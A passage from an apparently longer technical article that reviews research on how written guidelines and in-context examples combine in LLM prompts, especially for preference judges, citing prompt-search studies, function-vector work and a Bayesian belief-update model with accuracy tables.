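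A single correct example with the other label brought accuracy back from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. Even random labels could lower accuracy. With four possible labels, they gave accuracies of 45% to 73%, compared with 78% to 92% for balanced ones. Si and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models are better at following flipped labels, so the early results may understate how much a modern judge learns from the labels in its examples, whether right or wrong.

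Liu used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the effect should be less extreme in a typical judge. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the gap between uniform and balanced labels shrank to 18 points when the prompt used the model's normal chat format. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the gap reversed.

The developer of a preference judge can easily avoid giving every example the same answer letter by swapping the two responses in half of the examples. Swapping changes the letter but not which response is preferred, so it doesn't remove patterns in the content. If the longer response wins before the swap, it still wins afterwards, and the developer has to find examples in which the shorter response wins to break that pattern.

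Examples can also reduce accuracy when every label is correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording the examples on a sentiment task, without changing the right answers, consistently lowered accuracy, sometimes below its level with no examples. So if a judge becomes less accurate when examples are added, that doesn't necessarily mean the examples contradict the guidelines.

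### Examples that contradict each other

Examples can also conflict with each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four small models on two tasks that are impossible without examples. In one, the model must infer which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. If the examples include 3 ? 4 = 7 and 5 ? 2 = 7, the symbol means addition. The researchers changed the answer in one example to fit another operation, such as 3 ? 4 = 12 for multiplication.

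One changed example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across both tasks, and by 58 points in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained eight examples and the other seven were correct. When the changed example made Qwen3 4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's operation 81% of the time. The effect also depended on where in the prompt the changed example appeared.

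The models gave the single contrary example far more weight than an ideal learner would. Suppose such a learner considers only addition and multiplication, starts by treating them as equally likely, and assumes that each example has a 90% chance of following the true rule. Each example then changes the odds by a factor of nine, so seven examples of addition and one of multiplication leave odds of 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, in favour of addition.

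Preference labels probably conflict more often than arithmetic examples do. If each label has a one-in-ten chance of going against the standard that the judge should learn, a set of eight has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of containing at least one such label. However, a preference judge depends less on its examples, because it can usually do fairly well without any. A written guideline might protect it further by showing which verdict is inconsistent with the rest. Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

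### A direct test on preference judges

None of these studies varies conflicting examples and guidelines independently in a preference judge. Experimenters could start with a guideline and eight examples that follow it, then reverse the verdicts on one, four or all eight. They would run each set of examples with and without the guideline and compare how much accuracy falls. If reversing four verdicts lowers accuracy by 15 points without the guideline and by 5 with it, the guideline has reduced the drop by 10 points.

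Experiments in which examples contradict a guideline should use test pairs whose human labels are known to follow the guideline, since otherwise a judge could gain accuracy by disobeying it. They should also include both a familiar rule, such as preferring correct answers, and a rule that a judge would not guess, such as preferring answers that contain no examples. Comparing the two would show whether guidelines need more protection from contradictory examples when the model's training doesn't support them.

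Such a test needs far fewer comparisons than a test for small interactions. By the earlier formula, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power takes about 590 separate comparisons per prompt, compared with 14,700 for a two-point difference.

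## Evidence from prompt search and from inside the model

Large crossed experiments are easier to run on tasks such as logic puzzles and exam questions than with preference judges, because a program can mark every answer. Many of these experiments come from research on prompt search, in which a program looks for the prompt that gives a model the highest accuracy. Other researchers have compared what instructions and examples do inside the model.

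### How a program searches for a prompt

The program needs a validation set, a collection of questions with known answers. It tries a prompt on these questions, counts the correct answers, and uses the score to decide which prompt to try next. Once the program has used up its budget, the researchers test the best prompt on new questions.

The program searches for instructions by having a second model write them. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of doing this. APE paraphrases the instructions with the best scores so far. OPRO shows the second model earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. ProTeGi has the second model revise the current instruction based on the mistakes made under it, and PromptAgent does much the same with a more elaborate search.

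Searching for examples doesn't require a second model. Whenever the model answers a validation question correctly, the question, the answer and any reasoning the model wrote can serve as an example. The program can try random sets of three and keep the best. It can then improve that set by swapping one example at a time, which Wan and colleagues call mutation.

### Chosen examples and optimised instructions

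Wan and colleagues crossed these methods on more than 20 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each search could try 32 prompts. The bare prompt contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The instructions in this table come from ProTeGi, the best of the four methods overall. The examples come from mutation, or from random search in the case of MMLU:

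| Model and test | Neither | Instruction | Examples | Both | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.30% | 68.13% | 72.92% | 77.29% | −3.46 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.14% | 65.91% | 75.77% | 79.01% | +0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.07% | 80.39% | 82.42% | 84.49% | −3.25 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.77% | 69.73% | 72.75% | 72.31% | −4.40 |

Well-chosen examples beat optimised instructions in every row, by 2 to 10 points. The choice of examples mattered. With three random examples, PaLM 2 scored only 66.91% on BIG-Bench Hard, slightly less than with the optimised instruction. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.43% with every available example in its prompt, 2 points less than with only the best three.

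Using both instructions and examples gave the highest accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, but their gains partly overlapped. For PaLM 2, the separate gains add up to 20.5 points and the full prompt gained 17.0, although Wan and colleagues call the combination "greater than the sum of its parts". With each of the other three instruction methods, the combined gain also fell short of the sum, by 1.3 to 5.5 points. On MMLU, adding the instruction to the examples lowered accuracy slightly.

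The full prompts also benefited from two searches. To check whether this explained their lead, Wan and colleagues split a total of 32 trials between instructions and examples. Every split they tried did better than using all 32 trials on either one alone.

The program collected the examples again after choosing an instruction, so this is not a clean 2×2 comparison. The examples in the full prompt show the model already following that instruction, which may make the instruction partly redundant. Some optimised instructions also contained examples. On an adjective-ordering task, ProTeGi's best instruction included four worked questions, apparently copied from its analysis of earlier mistakes. The full instruction scored 84.5%, compared with 71.0% without the worked questions and 80.5% for the worked questions alone.

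Gains this large probably won't carry over to preference judges. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, a series of people each say whether the previous person lies, and the model must work out whether the last one tells the truth. Examples raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 55% to 97%, largely because they set out the reasoning one person at a time and the model copied the method. A judge deciding between two answers about freezing rice has no comparable procedure to copy. Lee and colleagues used a larger version of PaLM 2 as the judge in their experiment, and choosing the best of ten random examples produced no gain.

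### Searching for both at once

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, treat a prompt as an ordered list, with an instruction followed by five examples. An embedding model turns the list into numbers, and a small neural network learns from past trials to predict the validation score from these numbers. The next prompt to try is the one with the highest value of

predicted score + ν × uncertainty

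The second term favours prompts for which the network's predictions are uncertain, and ν sets its weight. Reordering the examples changes the numbers, so the search can also find which order works best.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare this joint search with a search for examples alone. On the 17 tasks that left room for improvement, adding an instruction raised accuracy on 13, lowered it on three and made no difference on one. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 100%, was on a task that asks for the second letter of a word, a rule that fits in one short sentence. The largest loss, from 73.3% to 45.0%, was on a task where the model has to infer a formula such as y = −4x + 6 from examples, some of them wrong. An instruction can't help much on that task unless it states the numbers in the formula.

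Many of these differences are tiny. Judging by the scores, the validation set seems to have had only 20 questions. If so, five of the 13 gains amount to one more correct answer in one of three runs. The search also chose its prompts using these questions, which tends to favour whichever search has more options. The comparison had no instruction-only prompt, so I is unknown.

In another experiment, more relevant to judges, they trained an open-weight model, Vicuna, on three of the tasks and repeated the search for examples as training went on. At first, the examples EASE chose beat the best of many random sets by roughly 3 to 10 points, but the lead shrank to nothing as the model learned the task. Current judges have presumably learned a good deal about which answers people prefer, so searching for better examples may help little on ordinary questions.

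### Instructions alone with newer models

Wan and colleagues' result may also depend on the age of the models. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched for instructions alone and did better than MIPROv2, a leading method that searches for both instructions and examples. GEPA has a model read a record of its own attempts, including feedback such as an error message or a failed criterion, and then rewrite the instruction. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation question, even if its average score is mediocre, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

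On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, the starting prompts averaged 53.0%, MIPROv2 58.7% and GEPA 65.2%. GEPA also scored higher than MIPROv2 with Qwen3 8B, at 54.9% to 47.8%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's lead partly to newer models being better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes.

The comparison doesn't show that examples have become useless, because the two methods search differently and GEPA learns from written feedback. GEPA's instructions can also include small illustrations, such as a suggested search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". A better test would add chosen examples to a GEPA prompt, which this comparison didn't do.

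Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with and without examples. Including examples raised the average score across six tasks from 57.1% to 58.7%, but the gain came entirely from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Searching for instructions alone had found no improvement on that task, and including examples raised accuracy from 38% to 58%. On the other five tasks, the average fell from 61.0% to 58.8%. The largest loss, 8.5 points, was on a task that involves keeping private information out of requests to another model.

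GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's. More recent work, such as *AdaGEPA* (2026), examines how to allocate feedback in this kind of search.

### A search over judge prompts

*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) applied prompt search to judges, mainly ones that grade single answers. It varied eight features of the prompt, including the number of examples, the scoring criteria, the scale and the order of the parts. These features allow 12,960 combinations, and the search tested 71 of them for each quality the judges graded, such as the coherence of a summary.

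HPSS estimates an "advantage" for each option, which is how much that option improves agreement with human scores compared with the other options for the same feature. It sometimes uses these estimates to try the untested combination with the highest total advantage across the eight features. This step assumes that the effects of different features add. The assumption seems to be a useful approximation, since removing the step lowered Qwen2.5 14B's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.697 to 0.664 on dialogues, though only from 0.560 to 0.555 on summaries.

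These are the average advantages for examples and criteria, presumably in hundredths of a correlation:

| Option | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| Three examples | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Five examples | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Ten examples | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| No criteria | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Criteria written by people | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Criteria written by the model | −0.6 | +0.2 |

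Ten examples were the best option for GPT-4o mini and the worst for Qwen. Human-written criteria helped both models slightly. But these averages are small compared with their variation between datasets and qualities (standard deviations of about 2 to 3). They also describe each feature separately, so they can't show whether examples helped less when the prompt had criteria.

Wen and colleagues also added examples to a fixed prompt designed by other researchers. With 20 runs per answer, the examples improved agreement on four of five datasets for GPT-4o mini and three of five for Qwen. The correlation rose by about 0.01 on average for each model. If Kendall's τ rose by a similar amount, the share of answer pairs in the right order would increase by less than one percentage point. Among the prompt-search results, these are the closest to preference judging and show the smallest gains.

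### Examples and rules in chat models

Examples can help a model before it is trained to follow instructions but harm its performance afterwards. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, studied URIAL, a prompt meant to make a base model, which is trained only to predict text, behave like a chatbot. The prompt contains rules for a helpful assistant and three example answers. It raised the base version of Mistral 7B's first-turn score on MT-Bench from 6.52 to 6.99 out of 10, and nearly all of the benefit came from the examples.

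The instruction-tuned version of the same model needed no such help:

| Prompt | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.92 | 7.18 | 7.55 |
| Rules | 7.80 | 7.15 | 7.48 |
| Rules and three examples | 7.58 | 6.48 | 7.21 |

The rules lowered the average by 0.07, which is within the variation between runs. Adding the examples lowered it by a further 0.27, a clearer loss. Most of that second drop came from the second turn, possibly because the examples showed only single-turn conversations. A preference judge gives one verdict, so the first-turn loss of 0.22 is more relevant.

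Most judges are instruction-tuned models too, and a few examples may disrupt behavior that their developers trained with far more data. However, URIAL's examples show a particular style of answer, including a cheerful greeting, and a judge that returns a single letter has little style for examples to change. The table covers only one small model, and it doesn't provide a value for I because it has no prompt with examples alone.

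### Function vectors

We would have more reason to expect instructions and examples to overlap if they worked through the same mechanisms inside a model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* using function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that make a model perform a task. The study used 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into Spanish.

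The method relies on attention heads, small components in each layer of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To extract a function vector from examples, the researchers take these steps:

1. They give the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as "Japan: Tokyo", and a new question. They keep the prompts that the model answers correctly and average each head's output at the last token.
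2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from step 1. They measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.
4. They repeat this for every head and select the 20 with the largest average effect across tasks.
5. They add up these heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

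To study instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the examples with a sentence such as "Map country names to their capitals". They replaced the shuffled answers with random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for a different task.

Each vector was tested by adding it to the model's internal activity about a third of the way through its layers. When the prompt contained only the question, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

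The two sets of 20 heads were mostly different. They shared seven heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. This is still far more than chance would produce. The smaller models have 672 heads each, so two random sets of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 672 = 0.6 heads on average, and the figure for the larger models is 0.4. Instructions and examples therefore seem to use partly overlapping mechanisms.

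Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models. Davidson and colleagues take this as some support for combining instructions and examples in a prompt. But in a control experiment, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding two different vectors. So some of the benefit must come from adding a larger amount in the same direction, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from the different information in the two vectors.

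Different heads can also carry the same information, so guidelines and examples might correct the same mistakes even if they affect a judge's verdict through different heads. The tasks Davidson and colleagues used are also very different from judging. They left out several classification tasks, including sentiment, because the instructions often didn't specify the answer format. Those were probably the tasks most like choosing between A and B.

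### Prompting as an update of beliefs

The belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, introduced earlier, makes a more exact prediction about how two influences combine. They varied the number of examples and also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its internal activity, much as Davidson and colleagues did. As the number of examples grew, the model's behaviour changed along an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted that curve. A simplified version of their account is

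log-odds = starting belief + effect of steering + c × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, c is the strength of their evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose value. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to Llama 3.1 8B, and it predicted results they had held back from the fit. They also tested two other models of similar size.

Suppose that a written instruction acts like steering. This is plausible, since a vector extracted from an instruction can make a model perform the task, but it goes beyond the curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. Take an unfamiliar task with a starting belief of −2, an instruction worth +1, c = 1 and α = 0.5:

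| Examples | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 16 | 88% | 95% | 7 |

These are probabilities of the right answer to one question. The instruction adds the same amount of evidence in every row, but I is +8 points with four examples and −8 with sixteen. A preference judge usually starts above 50%, where the curve is flattening. If its accuracy follows a similar curve, independent guidelines and examples together should raise it by slightly fewer percentage points than the sum of their separate gains.

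The shape of the curve can't explain all of the overlap that Wan and colleagues found, because three of their four interactions stay negative in log-odds. Some of the evidence was probably redundant. In Bayesian terms, the examples contribute only what they say beyond the instruction:

log Bayes factor(both) = log Bayes factor(instruction) + log Bayes factor(examples, given the instruction)

The last term is large when the readings that still fit the instruction predict different verdicts on the examples. The chicken example meets this condition if the guideline is "prefer the more concise response". A developer could look for such examples by running the judge several times with only the guidelines and picking comparisons on which its verdicts vary. However, human labels may also be less reliable on close comparisons.
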